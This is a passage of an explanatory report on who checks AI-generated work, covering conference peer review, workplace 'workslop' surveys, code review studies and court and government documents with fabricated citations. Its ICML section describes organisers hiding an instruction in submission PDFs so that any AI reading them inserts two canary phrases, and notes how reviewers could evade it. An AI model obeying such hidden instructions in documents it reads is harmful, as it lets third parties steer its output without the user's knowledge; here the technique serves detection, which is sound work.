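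ICLR tried automating the search for fabricated references in 2026. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, regardless of their reviews, and offered an appeal. Although the rule punishes careless authors, the chairs had to do the work of confirming the fabrications.

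### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Reviewers use AI too. Pangram's software classed 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi counted only several hundred entirely AI-written papers among about 19,000, though ICLR had already removed some others. AI seems to have replaced human reviewers more often than human authors at this conference.

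The 21% is a detector's estimate, and the detector's error rates come from Pangram, the company that sells it. When Pangram ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, which people had written without chatbots, it classed none as fully AI-generated. It classed about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited and one in 1,000 as lightly edited. Even if it wrongly classed one human review in 10,000 as fully AI-generated, that would account for only about eight of the 15,899 reviews it classed that way.

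However, the test does not account for reviewers who form their own opinion and ask AI to polish the wording, which ICLR allowed within limits. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which five detectors, tested on 50,156 reviews, often mistook such polished reviews for AI-written ones. The 21% may therefore include reviewers who did read the paper. It may also omit people who disguised their use of AI.

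### The ban at ICML

ICML produced firmer evidence because it could confirm cases. In 2026, one of its two reviewer policies banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging papers or drafting reviews. ICML did not apply the ban to any reviewer who had insisted on using AI.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the policy on LLM use. They hid an instruction in each submission's PDF telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

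The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Somebody checked every case by hand. The organisers calculated a 0.0001 chance that the method had wrongly flagged even one review. But guilty reviewers could easily avoid detection by retyping the text or removing the instruction.

Other measures suggest that many reviewers used AI despite the ban. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs, 22.5% of reviewers working under the ban admitted using AI. Pangram's software classed 52.2% of reviews in that group as human-written and found some sign of AI in the other 47.8%, though ordinary grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, may have left some of those traces. The 1%, 22.5% and 47.8% figures measure different things, and only the 1% consists of confirmed cases.

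ICML removed the offending reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. NeurIPS had applied the same penalty in 2025, but only in 11 cases of grossly negligent reviewing. These penalties give reviewers a reason to take care, but also punish co-authors who did nothing wrong. Authors now have to consider whether they can trust the colleague who reviews on their behalf.

### How the burden reaches the area chair

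A reviewer who submits an AI's opinion saves several hours, but someone else must then check whether the opinion is sound. The authors have to respond to it first. Emi mentions an author who received a review with 40 AI-generated questions. The area chair then has to decide whether the criticisms are right, and may have to do the reviewer's job of reading the paper closely.

ICLR's procedure made this transfer explicit. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about any review that both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated. They asked the chairs to consider this when assessing the review, but did not penalise reviewers on that evidence alone, since a detector can't determine whether a judgement is valid. An area chair with 13 papers and four reviews for each would have 52 reviews to read, about 11 of them AI-written if Pangram's estimate is right.

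Penalties can also add to the chair's work. At ICML, some area chairs had to find new reviewers after the organisers deleted reviews, and Agarwal and colleagues warned that people whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding. Chairs are also starting to take more of the blame. Under NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, area chairs who submit demonstrably poor assessments in 2026 risk having their own papers rejected.

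AI-assisted reviews are not always worse, though. ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to its two policies. Under the permissive one, reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Average scores were almost identical (3.32 against 3.31), as were acceptance rates. Emi, by contrast, found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, but those reviewers had chosen how much AI to use, and lenient or hurried people may be more likely to use it. ICML compared rules that many people ignored, so its experiment shows that the choice of rule barely mattered but is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself.

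### Forty-five scientists compare human and AI reviewers

Whether an AI review creates work or saves it depends on how good its criticisms are. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists from the relevant subfields to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

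The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model received the manuscript as it stood before review, along with any code and supplementary files, and could make up to five criticisms per paper. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper for comparison.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
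|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but raised fewer trivial points. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin. The five-criticism limit probably helped it, because the human reviewers could list any number of minor points, which lowered their percentages. The scientists gave full marks in 544 ratings of the best humans' criticisms and in 259 ratings of GPT-5.2's. An author would have learned more from the best human but would also have had more to read.

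About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers were especially good at laborious checks. For a paper on neural networks in physics, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the submitted code, which nobody else had done, and found that readers could not tell which version the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

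The AI reviewers' most common fault was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not releasing enough material for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although the laboratory, CERN, normally keeps such material internal. Another common fault was reporting that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, but the paper included an equation and several lines on the correction.

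Such errors take a lot of work to check, because someone has to search the whole paper to show that the supposedly missing material is there. Three AI reviewers would make about 13 criticisms per paper, of which about two would be wrong. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human.

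All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI would stop a fatally flawed one. No one planted errors in the papers, so the study also couldn't detect faults that every reviewer missed. Newer models did not clearly do better on the benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from the ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 found 39% of the humans' best criticisms, compared with 38% for the earlier Opus 4.5.

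Conferences have started to use AI reviewers. In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, provided an AI review alongside human reviews for each of 22,977 submissions. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), people surveyed afterwards preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but found them more likely to exaggerate minor issues and contain technical errors.

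### Making authors review

One reform is to make authors share the work of reviewing. For each paper submitted to ICML, the authors must nominate one qualified co-author as a reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to organise the conference. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, those who neglect this duty may lose all their submissions.

The rule links the supply of reviewers to the number of papers. If each paper needs four reviews and brings one reviewer who writes four, the conference can grow without running short of reviewers. But one person can cover several papers. The 398 reviewers whom ICML penalised covered 497 submissions, or 1.25 each. If that ratio held for everyone, each reviewer would need to write five reviews.

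Compulsory reviewing can increase the number of reviewers, but Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, object that it cannot create scarce expertise or match it to the right papers. It also brings in people who would rather not review. Of the 506 reviewers caught breaking ICML's ban, 398 were serving because of their own submissions. Without knowing how many such reviewers worked under the ban, we can't say whether they broke it more often than volunteers did.

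A milder approach is to ask reviewers to improve what they have written. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative. This approach returns the work of improving a review to the reviewer before the review reaches the area chair.

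### Limits and fees

Conferences could also reduce the number of papers by charging a submission fee, which would replace some of the effort that AI has removed. Suppose acceptance is worth 1,000 to an author and preparing a paper costs 200. Submitting is then worthwhile if the paper has at least a 20% chance of acceptance. If AI cuts the cost to 50, a 5% chance is enough. A fee of 150 would restore the 20% threshold and pay four reviewers 37.50 each.

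This example is hypothetical, since none of the three conferences has published a test of such a fee. A flat fee would deter students and researchers in poorer countries more than well-funded laboratories. Refunding it on acceptance would help authors with strong papers, and a fee of about 190 would then have the same deterrent effect. Either version works only if authors can judge their chances, but the NeurIPS experiments with two committees suggest that luck decides many cases. More random decisions give authors more reason to submit weak papers.

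A cap on papers per author requires no fee, but it treats a careful tenth paper the same as a careless one, and a large laboratory could get around it by dividing its papers among its members. Limits can also move the work to other people. Ma reports that in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work, but reviewers at a journal or conference must now approve a survey before it can be posted.

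ICML has tried helping authors check their own work with a Google tool that gave them private feedback before the deadline, as Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Authors who fix a fault at that stage spare every reviewer from having to find it, but the tool doesn't help when authors ignore it.

### Supervising an AI reviewer

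Wang and colleagues propose that someone else check a reviewer's judgement before it influences the decision. In one version, two people write full reviews, and an AI checks whether their criticisms are sound and what score they support. The AI also writes a review without a score, and two other people assess it before giving their own scores, so the paper still ends up with four judgements.

*F* is the human work in a full review, and *S* is the human work in supervising an existing review. The table shows the total human work for each paper, with an example in which a full review takes four hours.

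| Arrangement | Human work | Hours if *S* = 1 | Hours if *S* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent reviews | 4*F* | 16 | 16 |
| Four reviews, each checked by another person | 4*F* + 4*S* | 20 | 28 |
| Two human reviews checked by AI, and one AI review checked by two people | 2*F* + 2*S* | 10 | 14 |

In the first arrangement, four reviewers do all the work. The second keeps their work the same and adds four supervisors, so it always takes more work. The third saves time whenever supervising takes less time than a full review, because two supervisors replace two reviewers who would have read the paper from scratch. The conference pays for the computing.

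The area chair may also have more work, since there are more opinions to reconcile, although flawed ones may be easier to spot. If the third arrangement took the chair an extra hour per paper, reviewers at a conference the size of ICML would still save about 148,000 hours when *S* = 1, but each area chair would work 14 more hours.

The comparison also treats all judgements as equal, although the third arrangement has two full human reviews and the first has four. A conference could save even more time by using two human reviews and no AI, which would take eight hours per paper. The AI review is worth having only if it and its supervisors catch enough of what the two missing reviewers would have found. If reviewers miss errors independently and detect them at the rate in Schroter and colleagues' first paper, two reviewers catch 49% of major errors and four catch 74%. To match four reviewers,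 the AI and its supervisors would have to catch about half of the errors that the two full reviewers missed.

Wang and colleagues had four people supervise an AI's review of one paper that ICLR had rejected. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, though nobody measured the time it took. The area chair found their own job neither easier nor harder. Only two of the four supervisors consulted the paper itself. The four scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas ICLR's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI's detailed review may have drawn the supervisors towards the same middling view.

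The saving may therefore depend on supervisors not reading the paper. To check whether a correction is missing, a supervisor has to look for it in the paper, and *S* then approaches *F*. A supervisor who trusts the AI finishes quickly but adds little to what it wrote, which is the risk of automation bias seen in the earlier experiments.

In its *ai reviewing experiment*, NeurIPS plans to compare reviewers who work with an AI under minimal guidance with those given more structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked. Their ratings can show which reviews chairs find more useful, but a chair who has not found a paper's errors can't tell whether the reviewer missed them. Planting errors in a few consenting authors' papers, as the BMJ did, would directly measure how many errors reviewers miss.

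## What workers report in surveys and interviews

Conferences and coding platforms record who reviewed what, but most memos, slides and reports pass between colleagues without such a record. To learn who checks these documents, researchers have to ask the people involved.

### The workslop survey

Researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" in the Harvard Business Review in September 2025. They had surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month, and each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

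Colleagues at the same level were the largest source of workslop, or poor AI-generated work. Built In gives their share as 40%, while Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, puts it at just under half. Both report that 18% came from people the recipient managed and 16% from the recipient's managers. A manager can send a poor draft back, but an employee who gets one from their manager may have to repair it quietly, much as Grudin thought people would put up with recorded messages from their superiors.

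There are two reasons to treat the 40% with caution. BetterUp sells coaching and software, and advertises them as a remedy on the same page as the figures. The survey also relied on recipients to identify workslop, although they often couldn't know whether AI had written a document. As Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, people wrote poor memos long before AI. Recipients may therefore have blamed AI for some poor work that people wrote themselves. They would also have missed any AI-written report that was wrong but convincing.

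BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures roughly match only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop (186 × 12 × 4,000 is about $8.9 million). Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

BetterUp also says that recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". This could mean that recipients would have spent about an hour and a half on the same item anyway, in which case AI added only 20 minutes and the cost per affected employee would fall from $186 to about $34. It could instead mean that the sender would have needed an hour and a half to do the work properly. The sender would then have saved at most 91 minutes while the recipient lost 111, so the company would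 have been better off without the AI.

The same six researchers later published a fuller analysis, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), based on a representative survey of 962 US desk workers. Of these workers, 38% had received workslop, and they spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over everyone surveyed, that is about 1.3 hours a month, a real burden but less than 1% of a full-time job. The 38% is close to the earlier 40%, but this is weak confirmation because the same team asked similar questions and may have used some of the same responses.

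In the later analysis, 52.7% of respondents admitted sending some workslop. Respondents were more likely to send it if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked for an organisation that encouraged it, or felt unsafe speaking up at work. These are correlations, but they suggest that laziness isn't the only cause. An employee whose manager expects AI use, and who is afraid to admit not understanding the result, has reasons to pass it on unchecked.

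Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so or how important the tasks were.

### What colleagues expect of a sender

Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 more. In the survey, they asked what people considered good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". About 990 people answered in their own words, and the researchers used three AI models to help sort the answers into themes.

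Employees most often said (in 63.6% of answers) that the sender must read and verify the work before passing it on. In 21.8% of answers, they went further and said the sender must understand the work well enough to explain and defend it, though some people gave both answers. One employee said, "If you don't understand it, don't share it." In 18.9% of answers, employees described AI shifting work to recipients, who had to check claims, cut excess text or redo the task.

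These percentages measure how many people mentioned each point, not how many agreed with it. If the survey had asked whether senders should read their own documents, far more than 63.6% would probably have said yes. Similarly, only 8.8% said that a person should remain accountable for the check or that its depth should depend on the stakes, but the others may not have thought of it.

Some of the complaints were about respect as much as time. A lawyer objected to colleagues who asked an AI for legal analysis and then used it to argue against the lawyer's advice. Another employee wrote a document, and a colleague had an AI summarise it, then asked the author whether the summary was right. The author thought this was bad practice because the colleague could have read the document. The request did make sense under the economists' "least-cost avoider" principle, since the author could probably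 check the summary faster than anyone else.

The survey also asked some employees which qualities they wanted in an AI, including several about taking responsibility for the outcome. In 59% of the explanations they gave for their ratings of those qualities, employees said that a human had to remain accountable. Even if software takes over some of the checking, then, colleagues may be no more forgiving of the person who sent the work.

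### Why "please verify" annoys people

Fourteen of the employees (1.4%) specifically objected to AI-generated work sent with a request to verify it. One said such senders were "subcontracting the work to ME" and asked why a recipient should find time to proofread something the sender hadn't.

The wording matters because a general warning doesn't help the recipient check the work. In the example of the memo with 40 claims, "please verify" leaves the recipient with all 40 to check, which takes two hours. If the sender instead writes that they have checked 30 and that the other ten need someone who knows tax law, a suitable recipient who believes the note has only half an hour's work left. In the Microsoft survey, 4.8% asked for this kind of detail, such as which sources the sender had used and what remained unresolved.

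Even a bare "please verify" is more useful than silence, because a recipient who sees no warning may assume somebody has checked the output. But if the warning annoys recipients and they think less of the colleague who admits to not having checked, that colleague may leave it out next time and still not check.

### Why senders hide their use of AI

About 12% of the employees wanted colleagues to disclose whether they had used AI and how much of the work it had done, which would help recipients decide how closely to read. But senders have good reasons not to disclose this. Choudhuri and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the people who disclose it, and Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that others may judge them less competent. They also cite a study in which freelancers tended to assume that clients could recognise AI use and so didn't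 mention it, even though clients wanted to be told.

Employees' expectations also conflict. Some asked for disclosure, but 6% wanted AI-assisted work to sound like the sender, and a few of those thought good use of AI should leave no trace. Another 5% rejected special disclosure or thought the real lapse was not using AI. One of them admitted putting work through AI "because they tell me to" and said everyone else did the same, in which case readers would learn little from a disclosure label.

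In 15% of answers, employees described how, without a label, they judged from the document itself whether anyone had read it. About half of these answers mentioned stock phrases or formatting, such as long dashes. These clues are unreliable because a careful sender may check every figure but leave the AI's punctuation alone, and a careless one can ask the AI for a more natural style.

Some workers deliberately remove signs that AI wrote their text. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, a Nigerian business adviser described rewording AI text until it would be "difficult, if not impossible for people to know". Rewording can help a writer notice mistakes because it requires reading every sentence, but it can also make an unchecked claim look like the writer's own knowledge.

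Losing colleagues' trust can be a powerful penalty for sending careless work. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of the people in the BetterUp survey saw colleagues who sent workslop as less creative, capable or reliable, and that a third told teammates about it. In the terms of the economic models, recipients are fining careless senders. But they penalize work that looks careless, so a sender can avoid the fine either by checking the facts or by improving the prose, which now takes almost no effort.

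Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that each piece of shared work carry a short summary of who is accountable for it, what the AI contributed, what someone has checked, and what remains uncertain. The AI could draft the summary from the history of the work, and the sender would confirm it. If everyone had to supply one, honest senders would not stand out for disclosing their use of AI. But a sender who approves documents without reading them could do the same with the summary, so an organisation would have to compare some summaries with what people had done.

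### Code reviewers at a large company

Programmers who review code can say more precisely how the work has changed, because many did the same job before AI. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. They do not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there, so they and Choudhuri and colleagues may well have studied the same company.

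Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The table shows how often reviewers had other experiences and whether these had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now | Statistically significant change |
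|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | More often |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | More often |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% | More often |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% | More often |
| The reviewer found problems the author should have caught | 31% | 35% | 28% | None |
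| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | None |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% | Less often |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 14% | 24% | 31% | Less often |

Descriptions of code changes improved, probably because AI writes them readily and many authors used to leave them out. Some interviewees said, however, that AI-written descriptions tended to cover what had changed but not why. Authors also became less able to explain their changes when asked.

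Among survey respondents, 31% also said that authors showed a lack of respect for their time less often than before, while 22% said it happened more often. The interviewees were more critical. They complained of authors who passed review comments to an AI and returned its answers, and of mistakes that recurred because the AI had not learned from earlier reviews. One described "zero responsibility on the authors". Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees because they did the most reviewing, but sent the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The heaviest reviewers may therefore face the worst behaviour, which a company average would not show.

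Several interviewees said that code reviewers and authors now share responsibility differently. One used to read trusted colleagues' code less closely, but now checked every change as carefully as an intern's, because a colleague's track record is little help in judging code that the colleague may not have read. Another said that AI lets both sides avoid blame. The reviewer can say "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me", and the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote it that way.

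Many reviewers were tired as well as busy. In the survey, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Tiredness could make reviews worse even if companies gave people more time for them.

Only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers. Those with strong complaints may have been more willing to respond, though the busiest reviewers may have had no time. Newman and colleagues also asked each person just some of the questions, so each comparison in the table rests on only about 240 to 320 people. Samples of that size could easily fail to show a modest change in how often authors miss obvious problems.

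### AI help without relief

In the survey, 82% of all respondents had used AI for reviewing, most often to understand a change. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had sped up their reviews and 11% said it had slowed them down.

People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. AI may not have made their work harder, since overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it. One interviewee had written a reviewing agent after realising that reviews could otherwise fill an eight-hour day. Even if AI speeds up each review, reviewers save no time overall when the number and size of changes grow just as fast.

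AI code reviews also create work for the people who have to check them. When AI-generated comments appeared on a change, 89% of reviewers checked whether they were valid or relevant. More than a quarter said that the comments were hard or slow to verify at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee avoided running an AI review on colleagues' code because whoever starts the review has to verify all of its comments. If the company's bot posts the comments automatically, somebody else has to verify them.

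In Newman and colleagues' survey, the most popular remedy that did not involve AI reviewers was for authors to review their own work before submitting it. About 41% of respondents had used this or seen it used, and 27% chose it as one of the two most helpful measures. Assigning more people or hours to review was familiar to 31%, but only 11% chose it. Roughly two thirds of those familiar with self-review therefore chose it, compared with about one third of those familiar with adding people or hours.

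Most respondents were software engineers, who generally write code as well as review it, so many of those who favoured giving authors more to do would be accepting the duty themselves, not just imposing it on others. Their preference also matches the main expectation in the Microsoft survey, that the sender should check first. But it is only an opinion about what helps, since Newman and colleagues did not measure whether changes that authors had reviewed contained fewer errors.

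### Small businesses without a reviewer

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* draws on 2023 interviews with 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Twelve owned or had founded their businesses, and 21 dealt directly with clients. Often the business had nobody else to check the output, so the person who prompted the AI also had to decide whether it was fit to send, and stood to lose a client if it was not.

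The researchers call this final checking "release work". It includes verifying claims, finding sources a client could inspect, and deciding what not to delegate. One worker found that an AI's source links led to missing pages even when the answer seemed right, and had to find new references to defend the answer. A financial consultant said that AI had cut some two-hour tasks to 30 or 40 minutes. Such savings depend on how much checking remains, since a draft is of little use to a consultant who can't safely send it.

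Some workers tried to use AI to check AI output. The consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared their answers. Matching answers were reassuring, though tools trained on similar material can make the same mistake. When the answers differed, the worker had to choose between them. The head of business development at a Kenyan law firm asked an AI for the creation story of the Meru people, challenged its answers and received three different versions. The differences showed that something was wrong but not which version to believe.

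Only the law firm described a dedicated checker, a librarian who compared legislation with official publications to see whether Parliament had changed it. This gave the lawyers access to expertise and current sources that the AI lacked. In most of the other firms, the quality of the check depended on what one person happened to know.

Making one person responsible for the work, the checking and any mistakes removes the temptation to leave errors for a colleague. But it does not supply missing knowledge, which is a serious limit when people use AI for unfamiliar work. One partner in a supplies business had helped to write a proposal in a field where they had "no deep experience or understanding", and thought AI had made their contribution better than many experienced people could have managed. The partner may have been right, but was in a poor position to judge. A trainer in the power industry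 warned that people who use AI outside their expertise cannot review its output.

These interviews can't show whether small firms check more carefully than large ones. The researchers recruited only people who used AI at least three times a week, and the tools of 2023 were much less capable than today's. Some of the workers' objections are out of date, such as the complaint that ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021, but workers still need to justify their claims to clients.

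### Errors that recipients never notice

People can report only the errors they notice. Workers who recognize an obviously padded or confused document as workslop can still mistake a fluent report with a wrong figure for good work. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, for example, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so they could not have reported them.

This problem affects one of the more reassuring results from Newman and colleagues, that reviewers did not report a significant rise in problems that authors should have caught. Many of these reviewers were reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, and a reviewer who looks less closely finds fewer problems. Authors may have been as careful as before, or they may have become more careless while reviewers missed more of the resulting problems.

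For the same reason, people are poor judges of their own checking. The 78% who said AI had improved their reviews may be right, but they were reporting an impression. In the circuit-board experiment, the people who followed the robot also thought they had worked hard, although they missed more defects.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed thousands of articles and online discussions to build a theory of how AI affects code review. Despite the volume of material, they treat it as arguments to be tested, partly because it over-represents enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and partly because AI may have written some of it. They had turned to opinions after failing to get clear answers from GitHub records. In those records, AI-written changes received more or less independent review than human-written ones depending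 on whether they counted the developer who had prompted the AI as a reviewer or as the author. Senders and recipients in an office disagree over the same question, since a sender may regard reading the AI's draft as a check and the recipient may regard it as the least an author can do.

An employer could find out more by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of the documents that employees had passed on, then comparing the errors they found with those the recipients had reported. This would show whether a team reports little workslop because its work is good or because nobody reads it closely. It would be expensive, since the experts would have to spend the time that the senders and recipients had saved.

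## Documented failures and the rules that followed

Few employers have experts recheck finished documents, but occasionally a judge, an opposing lawyer or an academic reads one closely and finds that nobody had read it closely before. In 2025 this happened with a lawyer's briefs in California, orders from two US federal judges, and a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Court papers, official letters and released emails record much of who did what.

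| Case | Who used the AI | Who passed the work on | Who was meant to check | Who found the errors | Who paid or took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California briefs | The plaintiff's lawyer | The same lawyer | The same lawyer | The appeal court | The lawyer, who had to pay the court $10,000 |
| New Jersey order | A law school intern | The judge's office | The judge and his staff | The defendants' lawyers | The intern, through unspecified action by the judge |
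| Mississippi order | A law clerk | The judge's office | The judge and his staff | The defendants | The clerk, through unspecified action by the judge |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte | Deloitte, then the department that published it | Deloitte, then the department | A university researcher | Deloitte, which refunded A$97,587 |

### Briefs that nobody read before filing

*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) was an employment case decided by the California Court of Appeal. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, wrote first drafts of his briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, checked the results for errors with other AI tools, and filed the final versions without reading them. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the words he attributed to them. He quoted one decision as condemning "frivolous litigation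 tactics", although a quick text search would have shown that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.

The court did not record the other AI tools' output. Those tools may have missed the fabrications or introduced some of their own, but either way no person checked the output before it reached the court.

Mostafavi said he hadn't known that AI could invent legal sources, and asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a penalty. The judges refused. They wrote that finding law to support an argument is the lawyer's job, and that they would not serve as his "backup appellate counsel". They said they had already spent excessive time searching for authorities that did not exist and then researching the issues without his help. They also quoted an earlier ruling that frivolous appeals delay other people's cases, some of which wait years for a decision. For these reasons, they made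 the $10,000 payable to the court. His client, Sylvia Noland, lost the appeal on its merits, and the judges saw no sign that she had known about the fabrications.

The defendants asked for all their lawyers' fees and got none. The judges denied the request because the defendants' lawyer had not alerted the court to the false quotations, and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's own order, and because the defendants had not documented their fees. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) presents the decision as making detection a form of "financial self-defense". That goes a little further than the ruling, which gave recipients a reason to look for an opponent's fabrications but created no duty to detect them. An opposing lawyer who looks up every citation and finds them all genuine still has to bill the client for the time,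 and the client has no prospect of recovering that money from the other side. Mostafavi could have made the same check once, before anyone else had to read the briefs.

### Court orders that skipped review

Both federal judges already had a review procedure. Judge Julien Neals (2025), of New Jersey, explained in a letter that his staff normally put every draft opinion through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. An order he issued on 30 June 2025, in a securities case against CorMedix, went through none of these checks. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research, against the rules of both the judge and the law school. The judge's office then mistakenly placed an early draft on the docket, the official record of the case.

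The defendants' lawyers wrote to Judge Neals three weeks later. According to Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, they complained that the order attributed two public statements to the defendants that were not in the cited sources, quoted words from earlier decisions that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. Neals withdrew the order the next day. Grassley objected that the replacement did not mention the withdrawn version, but Neals pointed to a footnote on its tenth page that did.

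Judge Henry Wingate (2025) gave a similar account of an order he issued on 20 July. The order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that prohibits diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*). A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and again an early version reached the docket without the usual review. The defendants asked for corrections, and Wingate replaced the order within three days. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

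Both accounts come from the judges themselves, and the letters share some sentences word for word, so they are not fully independent evidence. If the accounts are accurate, the reviewers never received the drafts, and nothing in the procedure prevented someone from publishing a draft without their review. These failures differ from the ones in the experiments because the reviewers had no draft to check, rather than relaxing because a machine or a colleague had already checked it.

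Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. This helps catch invented cases, because staff can't print them and a missing attachment is easy to notice, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the printouts.

Neals put his ban on AI research and drafting into writing and strengthened his review procedure. The stronger review may matter more than the written ban, since the intern had already broken a spoken ban and the law school's strict policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from adopting the technology than from banning it. A ban also gives an intern who uses AI anyway a reason to hide it from a reviewer, who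 would otherwise know to look harder.

### A government report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

The department did look at the references before publication. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" (DEWR, *Documents Released Under FOI*). Three links in the footnotes led to a "page not found" error, and several others contained stray spaces. But the references that later caused the scandal had no links, so clicking every link in the document would not have tested them.

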